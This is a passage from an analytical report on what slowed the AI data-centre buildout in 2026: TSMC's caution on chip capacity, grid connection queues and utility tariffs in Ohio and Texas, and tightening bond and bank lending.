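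Supply is less rigid than the two-to-three-year rule suggests, and the rule itself seems only approximate. TSMC announced its extra Tainan fab in October 2026 and expects production by the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. It may have prepared the site before the announcement. If so, a company can shorten the wait by preparing land and buildings early and buying the costly equipment once demand is clearer, much as Anthropic does with its data centres.

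#### Customers could pay for the risk

Prepayment would address TSMC's caution more directly, because customers would share the loss if a fab sat empty. TSMC doesn't need the cash itself, since it held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Huang said in January that TSMC was shouldering "a greater burden of CapEx investment for our customers", which suggests that customers were not carrying much of the risk of an empty fab.

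The four largest hyperscalers could afford to underwrite more fabs. Another $20 billion of fabs would cost less than 3% of what they plan to spend in 2026, and they would have to pay only for the capacity that stood idle. But each is tempted to let the others pay, and TSMC's policy may also stand in the way. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers while capacity is tight, yet a customer that had underwritten a fab would surely expect to be first in line for its chips.

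#### Rivals

Thompson thinks TSMC will build more only if it fears losing customers, so begging it to is pointless. A credible rival would add its own fabs and also push TSMC to build more. But Intel and Samsung need large customers before they can become credible, and those customers don't want to risk a product on an unproven process. They would all benefit from a second supplier, but each would prefer that another company go first.

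Wei's answers on competition changed over the year. In April he said TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not competitors. In July he said competition was the first thing he considered when he thought about business, and on the same call TSMC raised its budget. The timing fits Thompson's theory, but demand had also grown, and Wei named it as the main reason.

By then, TSMC's rivals had won some work. Samsung makes a specialised AI chip that Nvidia gained by acquiring another business, and it has signed deals with Elon Musk's companies. Intel has the support of the US government. In April, Wei called Intel "formidable" but said there were no shortcuts, since even a finished fab needs another one to two years to reach full output. In July, he said that changing suppliers is not like buying milk at a different shop. Wei has an interest in saying this, but Thompson, who would like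 TSMC to have stronger competition, agrees that switching is slow.

The most unusual challenge is Terafab, a chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX launched. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He left open who would own the plant but said TSMC would have to run it. TSMC was also considering its own fabs in Texas. If Musk's companies paid to build the plant and TSMC operated it, they would bear the risk of idle machines and TSMC would supply the skill that a newcomer lacks. That could add capacity faster than a rival starting from nothing. It would also leave TSMC with one fewer competitor and therefore less of the pressure that Thompson wants.

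### Was it caution, or something else?

An analyst on TSMC's January call said its AI customers had been short of chips since 2024. To prevent the earliest shortages, TSMC would have had to start building fabs in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so even a much bolder company would have had too little capacity. The time it takes to build fabs explains those early shortages better than caution does.

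TSMC's caution explains more of the shortage in 2026 and 2027. Fabs begun in 2023 and 2024 could have been producing by now, although Wei's figures imply that one begun in early 2023 would reach full output only between early 2026 and early 2028. If TSMC had spent as much in each of 2023 and 2024 as it did in 2025, it would have invested about $22 billion more, or 13% of what it invested from 2021 to 2025. By this rough estimate, if capacity grows roughly in line with spending, the extra money would have eased the shortage but fallen well short of closing a gap of 30% to 50%. TSMC could have closed more of the gap by spending all the extra money on 3-nanometre lines, but it would have needed to know in 2023 that this was the right node.

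A lack of equipment can't explain the low spending of those years. TSMC's 2026 budget is about twice what it spent in 2024, and in July Huang still saw no equipment bottleneck. Money wasn't short either, since TSMC ended 2025 with $98 billion in cash and securities after paying its dividends.

TSMC lacked confidence, and it had some reason to. Chips that run AI models still made up less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so in 2023 they were a small part of a business that depended heavily on phones and PCs. According to Wei, the markets outside AI reached bottom only in 2025. TSMC's order book in 2023 therefore had one exciting product and several weak ones. Thompson himself calls its behaviour "extremely rational". Its forecasts have since turned out too low even over short periods. For example, its expected growth for 2026 rose from about 30% to 44% in nine months. That looks more like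 honest pessimism than a plan to keep chips scarce.

Market power could still be part of the explanation. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.9% for 2025 as a whole. But a company making full use of its bargaining power would probably charge much more. Wei said in July that he would like a price four or five times higher but that his customers could not survive it, and that he wanted them to succeed. Because the price is below what many buyers would pay, more of them queue, and the gap between supply and demand looks larger than it would at a higher price. Charging more would shorten the queue but would not produce more chips in the short run.

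TSMC's caution may be becoming a less important limit on chip supply. In 2024 the company could probably have bought more equipment than it wanted. If toolmakers stay as stretched as Huang described in October, they may soon be unable to meet TSMC's demand, and the expansion that ASML announced in July is planned for 2028.

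## Do grid connection queues and utility contracts hold up data centres?

TSMC's staff visited American data centre sites in 2026 and were satisfied with the power supply. In August, developers in Texas were requesting about five times as much electricity as the state's main grid had ever supplied at one moment. This doesn't contradict TSMC's view, because most of the requested projects will never be built. But utilities still have to find out which ones will be, and meanwhile serious developers wait in the same queue as speculators.

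### From request to connection

A developer first applies to the utility that owns the local lines. The procedure varies by state. AEP Ohio, part of the multi-state utility group American Electric Power (AEP), is a good example because it publishes every step of the procedure for its *Data Center Tariff*. A tariff is a utility's schedule of prices and terms, which state regulators must approve.

A developer that wants 25 megawatts or more from AEP Ohio fills in a form giving the location, the final load and how quickly the load will grow. It must already own or lease the land, or hold an option on it. It then has 45 days to pay a study fee of between $10,000 and $100,000, or it loses its place in the queue. AEP Ohio's engineers work out which lines and substations the site needs. They aim to finish within 45 days, or 60 if the regional transmission network also needs upgrades.

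The customer then has 60 days to sign two contracts. Under the first, for construction, a customer that cancels or delays by more than a year must repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on the connection. The second, for service, sets the capacity, contract length and minimum payments. AEP Ohio adds the signed load to the forecast it sends to PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and plans any large new transmission lines. Service begins once the lines are ready.

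The steps before construction should take less than six months, and AEP Ohio came close to that the first time. The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025, and by September 8 developers had requested studies of 36 sites. AEP Ohio (2025) reported the results in a letter dated November 7, and the company had signed contracts by mid-February 2026. Construction takes much longer. AEP (2025) told PJM in September 2025 that it expected the new load to start arriving in 2031, although AEP Ohio later projected that the signed projects would be in service by 2030. A developer that applied in the summer of 2025 may therefore wait about five years for power, and studies and contracts take only about seven months of that.

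Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues. Plants add power to the grid and data centres draw it, so engineers check their requests for different problems, and the grid operator PJM handles them in separate processes. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 gigawatts of plants and storage waiting for a connection in the United States. Developers had built only 13% of the capacity that joined this queue between 2000 and 2020. The plant queue matters to data centres because a region short of electricity may be unable to serve them until new plants connect. PJM (2026) now has a fast track for up to ten large plant requests a year.

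### How much of the queue is real?

The requests for new load are far larger than the grids they would join.

| Area | Large-load requests | Highest demand so far | Requests as a multiple of that demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas | 474 GW (August 2026) | 91.1 GW | 5 |
| Oncor, the Dallas utility, part of ERCOT's grid | 312 GW (September 2026) | 33.3 GW | 9 |
| AEP Ohio, before its 2025 tariff | 30 GW | 8–10.5 GW in recent years | 3–4 |

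The ERCOT total comes from Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, and the Oncor figures come from Nexithon Technologies. PJM has no comparable total because data centres apply to local utilities, which pass their forecasts on to PJM.

Walton reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026) that the Texas queue stood at 438 gigawatts in June, almost 90% of it for data centres. If data centres made up the same share of the queue in August, building them all would cost about $19 trillion at Epoch AI's typical price. That is about 20 times what TrendForce expects the big cloud companies to spend in 2026, so most of the queue can't be real.

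Connection requests cost little, which explains much of the excess in the queues. A developer that wants one gigawatt and doesn't know which utility can deliver first may apply to three of them, and the queues then show three gigawatts. Others apply without a tenant, hoping to sell a site with a power connection to somebody who has a tenant. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, blamed speculation by developers for overstated queues across the United States, especially in Texas. He didn't say by what percentage the queues were overstated, and this is hard to measure until developers have to risk some money.

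Texas has started to sort its grid connection requests. Oncor submitted 45 gigawatts, equivalent to about a seventh of its queue, to a new state process for classifying large loads. ERCOT conditionally accepted 24 gigawatts of this as base load, including 10 that were already running, and will study the other 21. An audit in December will check whether the developers told the truth.

### Why utilities are wary

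Suppose a utility builds $400 million of lines and substations for one data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 40 years. If the data centre closes after five, the utility still has $350 million to recover. Regulators can let it collect the rest from its other customers, or make its shareholders take the loss.

Unlike TSMC, a utility can't make a very large profit by guessing demand correctly, because regulators limit how much it can earn. In the newsvendor model, a thin margin is a reason to build only for demand that is almost certain. But regulators usually let a utility earn a return on the money it invests, so if other customers will cover the cost of idle lines, the utility has a reason to build too much. Howland reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026) that AEP raised its investment plan by 30% in October 2026.

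Other customers are often more cautious than the utility. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026), whose members are among those customers, argued that inflated forecasts lead utilities to overbuild and push up prices. It complained that AEP Ohio was using its data centre tariff to raise the forecast it gives PJM by more than 40% for each data centre. AEP counts new data centres at 85% of the capacity they request, because that is the highest minimum the tariff can make them pay for. But a data centre may use much less power than it has to pay for.

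### A tariff in numbers

AEP Ohio's tariff moves most of the risk of an idle line to the data centre. A customer that signs up for 500 megawatts has to pay for at least 85% of that, or 425 megawatts, even if it uses only 200. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys, which would have been 325 megawatts.

The contract runs for eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. During the build-up, the customer must contract for at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of its final capacity in successive years. If AEP Ohio charged $10 a month per kilowatt, a round number for illustration, the minimum bill would be $25.5 million in the first year and $51 million a year at full capacity. Over 12 years that comes to about $553 million, which is more than the $400 million of lines in the earlier example, though the payments also have to cover interest and the customer's share of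 the wider grid.

The customer must put up collateral worth half of that total, about $277 million, when it signs. AEP Ohio waives this for companies with good credit ratings and cash of more than ten times the collateral, here nearly $2.8 billion. Most hyperscalers would qualify, but a small developer would need a wealthy co-signer.

The customer can't leave the contract until nine years have passed, and must then pay three years of minimum charges, or $153 million. The contract has exactly three years left at that point, so leaving saves nothing. The customer may transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both sides have to attest that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer, which removes the profit from hoarding capacity and reselling it.

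A 500-megawatt site costs about $22 billion at Epoch AI's typical price, so the $277 million in collateral is a little over 1% of the project. That is a small sum for a company that intends to build, but it is prohibitive for a speculator who only has an option to buy land.

AEP Ohio makes fewer promises in return. It gives only a good-faith estimate of when service will start, and if the lines are late, the customer can ask the regulator to adjust the length of the contract. The customer pays no minimum charges while it waits, though, because the contract begins when service starts.

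### What happened to Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, and by the summer of 2025 it had 50 customers asking for 30 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Once the tariff took effect, developers paid for studies of only 13 gigawatts, at a cost of at most $100,000 per site. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, as reported in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Requests therefore fell by more than half when developers had to pay for studies, and by more than half again when they had to sign contracts.

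The company presented this as proof that the tariff had worked. Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that critics, including the manufacturers' association, replied that the original figures had been inflated. Both could be right, since a fee can reveal an inflated queue without having caused the inflation. Some of the missing 24 gigawatts may also have been real projects that went to states with easier terms. Technology companies had lobbied for shorter contracts and a more flexible build-up, so the terms evidently mattered to them.

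The biggest customers soon signed contracts despite strict terms. In October 2026, AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose by 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. AEP Ohio's contracts had already reached nearly 18 gigawatts in February, roughly twice the most its customers had ever used at once.

If developers in Texas dropped out at the same rate as in Ohio, about 89 of the 474 gigawatts in the queue would remain, almost as much as ERCOT's record demand. Texas would therefore have to nearly double its grid even if four-fifths of the queue were speculative.

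### The rules in late 2026

States regulate what utilities charge their customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. A data centre connection involves both, and the boundary between state and federal authority has caused delays. FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new business customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site.

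In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. It asked for faster studies, protection for other customers, rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant, and new kinds of service for customers that can cut their power use on request. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

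PJM had already proposed its own plan, which would have let it cut power to new data centres that had not brought matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate among customers, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). On November 16, PJM proposed studying new loads and new plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). If FERC accepts the proposal, the study stage will have a clear time limit, but building the lines will still take years.

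In August, Ohio's utility commission went beyond the state's tariff and ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from the effect of data centres on energy prices (PUCO, 2026). Even a data centre that pays for all its own lines can raise its neighbours' bills by bidding for the same electricity.

#### Texas stops to check

In June, the Texas regulator approved a process for studying Batch Zero, a first group of large projects. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data centre connections until the state had audited the whole queue, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed Batch Zero. Developers that don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effect on the community may lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

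The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of what a gigawatt costs to build. The delay probably matters more to developers than the money.

The audit serves two purposes. Checking owners and finances helps remove speculators, much as collateral does in Ohio, and could speed up the remaining projects. The questions about water and communities address complaints unrelated to whether a project is real.

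### Gas turbines

Many utilities and data centre developers want to burn gas, and large gas plants need turbines that only a few companies make. AEP has secured 13 gigawatts of them. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called turbines "a scarce resource" that would become more valuable, as Howland reported in *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines* (2026). The company will deploy them through 2031, but their capacity is less than a sixth of the large loads it has under contract.

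Turbine makers have the same reason for caution as TSMC. Around 2000, American power companies ordered turbines for many more gas plants than they ended up needing, and orders collapsed when the boom ended. A maker that doubles its factories now could face a similar slump in the 2030s. AEP's purchase is consistent with this caution, but also with a sudden rise in demand that no maker could have met quickly. The dates stretching to 2031 may also partly reflect when AEP wants its plants.

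Buying early protects AEP but worsens the shortage for later buyers. As with chips, some buyers may also reserve more turbines than they will use.

### Ways round the queue

A developer can supply its own power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, at the low end of the two to six years that large American plants have taken in the past. It estimated one to three years for a very large data centre. If construction on both starts together, the plant could be ready at about the same time as the data centre, well before the new lines in Ohio.

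The Japanese investor SoftBank is trying to bring its own power to data centres in Ohio. Its project combines about 10 gigawatts of data centres with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants and new high-voltage lines, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*. The gas plants would need nearly four-fifths as much turbine capacity as AEP has secured for all its customers. Developers who bring their own power can therefore end up waiting for turbines instead of power lines.

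Other equipment can avoid both, at a price. AEP plans a $4 billion fuel cell plant for Google and has agreed to buy up to 1.6 gigawatts of generators from the manufacturer Mainspring (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*). A data centre that generates its own power still has to follow the grid's rules if it stays connected. In AEP Ohio's territory, it needs equipment that can instantly cut its demand by as much as its generators produce if they fail.

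#### Using less when the grid is full

A grid has spare capacity for most of the year and runs short in a few very hot or cold hours. A data centre that agrees to use less in those hours can connect with fewer new power plants and lines. Lutz (2026) reported in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that OpenAI's contract for a 3.2-gigawatt site near Savannah, Georgia, includes 1 gigawatt of such flexibility. Southern, the local utility's parent company, had never before written this into a contract with a data centre.

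Flexibility in power use looks cheap for data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or nearly $1 million an hour. If OpenAI had to switch off 1 gigawatt for 100 hours a year, it would waste about $97 million, less than half a percent of the whole site's yearly cost. Batteries could keep some of those chips running through a short peak, but the owner would have to buy equipment it rarely used.

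Flexibility has limits. A company can pause a training job and resume it later, but customers using a chatbot on a hot afternoon won't wait, so an operator has to move their requests to another site or shut down less urgent work. A line that is overloaded every day would need far more than 100 hours of cuts.

### Oracle in New Mexico

Power problems at a data centre can affect the contracts between the companies behind it, as at Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico intended for OpenAI. Oracle is the tenant, and a company owned by Blue Owl is developing the site. In September 2026, Oracle cited possible delays in securing power when it sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside a company's control have kept it from meeting its obligations. Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*, traced the problem to a late pipeline.

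Oracle was using the notice to try to postpone the date on which its rent rises, not to pull out. Under the lease, Oracle is responsible for the power supply and cannot terminate for any reason, according to a person familiar with the contract whom Reuters quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity of about $3 billion while the project is under development, and expects to earn around 11% after completion. The difference is about $60 million a year, on a campus that would cost more than $100 billion to build and equip at Epoch AI's typical price.

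Oracle also said that the project was still on schedule to open in 2028. A tenant may claim force majeure before any delay has happened, to protect itself in case one does. Oracle's shares fell by about 4% in response to the notice, and The Information reported that it also made lenders look harder at their loan terms.

The parties had committed billions of dollars while the supply of energy was still in doubt, and no utility turned Oracle away, so this delay counts as an engineering and permitting problem. The caution came later, as a result of the power problem.

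### Opposition and the elections

By the autumn of 2026, data centres had become an election issue. Abbott had ordered the Texas audit three months before the November midterms, and Ohio's regulators had acted on energy prices two days later. On November 6, three days after the vote, Burke told investors that the results in Texas and elsewhere had made the outlook for data centres clearer. Vistra sells electricity, so he had reason to sound encouraging. A clearer outlook could also be a worse one for data centres, since officials who won by promising to protect household bills might make them pay more.

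Opponents can delay data centres without winning a ban. A requirement to disclose water use takes time to satisfy, and one town's refusal can force a developer to start again with a different utility. Contracts still kept growing, as AEP's October figures show. So far, opposition has changed the terms and timing of projects more visibly than the total power that utilities have agreed to supply.

### Caution, engineering or politics?

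Ohio is the best place to separate these causes because the dates are public. A developer that asked for power in 2023 and got it in 2030 would have waited about seven years. For about two of those years, AEP Ohio refused new data centres. It did so partly out of caution about speculative demand, but it also cited limits on its grid, so caution explains at most about two years of the wait. Studies and contracts took about seven months, and planning and building the lines will take most of the rest.

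After refusing new customers for two years, AEP Ohio signed some within seven months of the tariff taking effect, as the newsvendor model predicts when customers agree to pay for idle capacity. This suggests the delay was avoidable, since the company could have asked for the same collateral in 2023. However, the regulator would have had to agree, and it approved the tariff only after intense debate.

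A delay in one area has a smaller effect on the whole buildout, because a developer can look elsewhere before it commits to a site. While AEP Ohio was refusing new requests, utilities in Texas and Georgia were free to accept them. Competition for data centres keeps utilities from all being excessively strict, unless regulators impose similar terms everywhere. That may be happening, since Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that tariffs for large loads are spreading from state to state.

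Utilities have also already promised a lot of power. If all of AEP's 84 gigawatts were for data centres, filling them would cost about $3.7 trillion, nearly four times the capex TrendForce expects from the big cloud companies in 2026. Utilities now seem willing to sign contracts, but delivering the power on time is harder.

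## Have bond investors and banks stopped funding data centres?

A developer that can borrow can easily post AEP Ohio's collateral, but borrowing became harder in the autumn of 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described lenders as increasingly fearful and exasperated. They were still lending in early December, though. The riskiest borrowers went about two months without selling high-yield bonds, while the largest technology companies borrowed more than in any earlier year.

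### Who lends, and who takes the loss

The safest way to lend to the buildout is to buy a hyperscaler's own bonds. Microsoft, for example, repays its bonds from all its earnings, so if one data centre fails, its shareholders take the loss, and bondholders lose only if the whole company can't pay. Bondholders can still lose on paper, because old bonds fall in price when new ones pay more. From 2020 to 2024, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued about $35 billion of debt a year, according to Vanguard's figures in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. They issued $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026.

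A developer usually borrows from banks through a new company that owns only one site. The lenders can seize the site and its rent but have no claim on the developer's other property. Any loss falls first on the owners' cash, as at Abilene, and after that the lenders depend on the tenant. A lease with Oracle or Meta protects them well if the tenant must pay whatever happens, but not if the tenant can leave when the building is late.

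The banks that arrange a large loan usually sell parts of it to other banks and funds, a process known as syndication, and they take the loss if prices fall before they finish. Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Sumitomo Mitsui of Japan helped lead an $18 billion financing for Oracle's New Mexico campus, and that by October loans of that size for an Oracle campus had fallen to stressed prices.

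Developers and neoclouds with weaker credit ratings sell high-yield (junk) bonds. *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (赵, 2026) describes $1.1 billion of them that affiliates of Blue Owl and two partners sold in September for a site near Richmond, Virginia. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts for 15 years for $2.94 billion, or about $196 million a year, while the annual interest is about $102 million. But the bonds fall due after five years and the site opens only in 2027 or 2028, so the rent can't repay them in time and the owners will need a new lender in 2031. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds three steps below investment grade and said the key risk was their dependence on a single speculative-grade tenant. If CoreWeave failed, the bondholders would own an AI data centre at a time when few companies wanted one.

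CoreWeave also sells bonds in its own name. Unless these bonds are secured, their holders have no building or chips to seize and would probably recover less than CoreWeave's secured lenders if it went bankrupt.

Loans secured on chips have the opposite weakness, because the lender can seize the chips but their value falls every year. Chipmakers therefore often support these loans. Suppose a neocloud defaults while it still owes $60 million, and its chips sell for $25 million. The lender loses $35 million. If the chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips would be worth at least $50 million, the lender would lose only $10 million and the chipmaker $25 million. Nvidia offers such guarantees of chip value, along with financial guarantees and promises to rent computing itself, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). In a slump, Nvidia would be paying on its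 guarantees while selling fewer chips.

Private credit funds collect money from insurers, pension funds and rich families, who bear any losses, and lend it directly to companies without a public bond sale. These loans seldom trade, so outsiders can't see their prices fall, and most figures on the 2026 tightening come from public markets.

A developer with finished buildings can also issue asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the rents. Investors in the lowest-rated slice take losses first, and those in the top slice take them last. So a single data centre may have a dozen sets of creditors, and a pension fund can be exposed to it through several of them.

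### How the tightening began

Credit had been getting cheaper until the summer. Debt for a CoreWeave data centre cost about 10% in November 2025. In June 2026 the developer Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for one, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

Investors began to resist in August. East Money's *投资级评级却开出垃圾债收益？* (2026) reported that two subsidiaries of QTS, a data centre operator backed by Blackstone, had to offer a yield typical of B-rated junk bonds to sell a bond for sites in Georgia, even though it was likely to get an investment-grade rating. In mid-August a developer called Zenith Arc sold bonds for a data centre that the trading firm Jane Street will rent. Investors paid 99.5 cents on the dollar, and the yield rose further once the bonds began to trade.

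All four high-yield data centre deals between July and late September sold below face value, compared with three of the ten before them, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 董 (2026), in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, took from a report in The Information. Buyers of discounted bonds make a little extra profit when the bonds are repaid, so a discount, like a higher interest rate, makes borrowing more expensive. Fourteen deals are a small sample, but if the seven discounts had fallen at random, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that the latest four deals would all have one.

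The clearest case was CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is developing a data centre for Meta. In September it sold $2.3 billion of bonds with 7.875% interest at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount cost CleanSpark about $35 million and, if the bonds run for five years, raises their yield to about 8.25%. CleanSpark also promised to repay the principal in instalments, so that it would have less to refinance when the bonds mature. A tenant as rich as Meta used to be enough for investors, but these buyers also wanted payment for the risk that the developer would build late or badly.

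Later that month the Richmond bond for CoreWeave's site yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above the average for bonds with the same rating. In June, Applied Digital had paid 7% on a bond for a site with the same tenant. The bonds had different issuers, but the change in the market probably explains most of the difference in rates.

Hyperscalers also paid more to borrow. By late September their credit spread had risen by about 0.25 percentage points since the start of the year, compared with 0.04 for all investment-grade companies. Reuters put the spread on AI-related issuers at about 1.15 points, against 0.78 for the broader market, and reported that Alphabet had to offer a large concession on its August sale. The insurance broker Aon, by contrast, received $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion financing.

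Investors disagree about why spreads have widened. Russell Brownback of BlackRock called it a simple matter of supply and demand, since AI companies are selling so many bonds. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, thinks the market is reassessing how creditworthy the hyperscalers are. He points out that the cost of insuring their bonds against default has risen, while the cost for banks, which issue the most bonds, has not. If Brownback is right, spreads should narrow when borrowing slows, but if Slok is right, they will narrow only when AI earns enough to pay for the data centres. Both could be partly right, because a company that borrows far more becomes a slightly riskier borrower.

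### October and November

In October the yield on CoreWeave's own debt passed 15%. Its shares fell 15.5%, then recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company. Mills also cited Financial Times figures showing that AI-related debt sales worldwide had dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can swing a monthly total, so this overstates the change in lenders' attitudes, but an 80% fall is hard to explain by timing alone. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

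*AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ, draws on interviews with more than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers, who all said raising money was clearly harder than a few months earlier. At least 18 data centre financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets had double-digit yields. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to improve the terms for investors on a $5 billion loan for Volta, a neocloud, until it yielded more than 11%.

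Exit clauses worried these investors as much as interest rates did. One hedge fund had turned down a data centre deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar clauses that took effect after 180 days. A wait for power can easily last longer than that, so a developer with a slow utility may lose its tenant and the rent meant to repay the loan. Delays in getting power therefore also make credit harder to get, as with Oracle's notice in New Mexico.

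Then the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value in one day, and the Democrats, many of whom had pledged to oppose new data centres, won Congress in the midterm elections. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported on November 9 that some banks had grown reluctant to finance AI deals even with backing from Anthropic or Google. Two sources said the change had taken only a few days. They named no banks, and a reaction this sudden may fade almost as fast. More gradually, lenders were also starting to test whether borrowers could survive a recession and to read the clauses on when a big customer may leave.

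By then, the spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about half a point during the year, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI. This comparison differs from September's, but it suggests the gap had kept growing.

#### Banks pass on the risk

Banks were also trying to reduce their existing exposure. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026) cites a November report in the Financial Times that several international banks were selling debt tied to data centres and chips as public opposition grew. The Dutch bank ING was trying to sell about $500 million of data centre loans. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) reported that Barclays was buying insurance on its AI loans and that HSBC had considered doing the same.

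Insurance of this kind usually covers 20% to 50% of a loan and costs 50% to 70% of the profit the bank expects on the insured part. Suppose a bank expects to earn $20 million a year on a $1 billion loan and insures 40% of it for 60% of the profit on that part. It pays the insurer $4.8 million a year and keeps $15.2 million. The insurer takes on up to $400 million of the possible loss, and the bank has room for another loan. A bank that sells or insures its loans may therefore be preparing to lend more.

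Banks can sell data-centre loans or pass on their risk only while others are willing to take it on. Some of the insurers who usually do so said months ago that they were at or near their limits for data centres, according to a survey that JRJ cites. A lending executive at a large European bank said the bank was close to its own limit, and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months.

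The French bank Société Générale provided €7.2 billion of data centre finance in 2026 and sold more than half of it on, according to The News International's *SocGen announces AI slowdown* (2026). On December 1 Anne-Christine Champion, who helps run its investment bank, said the bank would tighten its lending standards. It was already changing its terms, refusing some deals and selling some of its exposure at a discount, JRJ's *法兴银行预计数据中心建设热潮将降温 拟收紧贷款标准* (2026) reported. Champion called this good risk management and said it did not reflect broader concern about the quality of the loans.

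Champion also expected fewer requests for finance, though still many by historical standards. "We don't see it yet fully, but we expect it," she said of the slowdown. If developers ask for less money, lending will fall even if no bank refuses a loan, so a drop in total lending wouldn't by itself show that banks had become more cautious.

Regulators may make banks more cautious. Officials at the European Central Bank are discussing whether to inspect how banks estimate the cash flow and collateral behind their data centre loans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026).

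### Did the junk bond market close?

High-yield bond sales for data centres stopped for two months and resumed in early December, according to 황 (2026), *AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀*, which cites Bloomberg. On December 7, Applied Digital and TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that now builds data centres, both offered new bonds. The table compares their terms, taken from Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-written market note, with those of earlier financings.

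| Month in 2026 | Borrower | Who will use the site | Amount | Cost to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Applied Digital | CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | 7% |
| September | CleanSpark | Meta | $2.3 billion | 7.875%, sold at 98.5 |
| September | Blue Owl affiliates and partners | CoreWeave | $1.1 billion | yield of 9.25%, sold at 98.5 |
| October | Volta (a loan) | Volta's customers | $5 billion | above 11% |
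| December | TeraWulf | Anthropic | $5.25 billion | on offer from December 7 |
| December | Applied Digital | Meta | $1.49 billion | on offer from December 7 |

Both December borrowers have a rich company backing their rent. Meta is Applied Digital's tenant, and Google has promised to cover Anthropic's rent to TeraWulf. Neither deal shows whether investors would again buy a bond that depends on CoreWeave alone.

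Some weaker companies still borrowed during the gap. Volta's loan went ahead in October. Nebius, a neocloud listed on Nasdaq, dropped a plan for a high-yield bond that month and instead took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup for data centres and chips. Applied Digital will use part of its new money to repay a secured bridge loan dated November 20, so it had found a lender while the bond market was shut. Nebius and Applied Digital had to pledge collateral, which leaves them less to offer the next lender.

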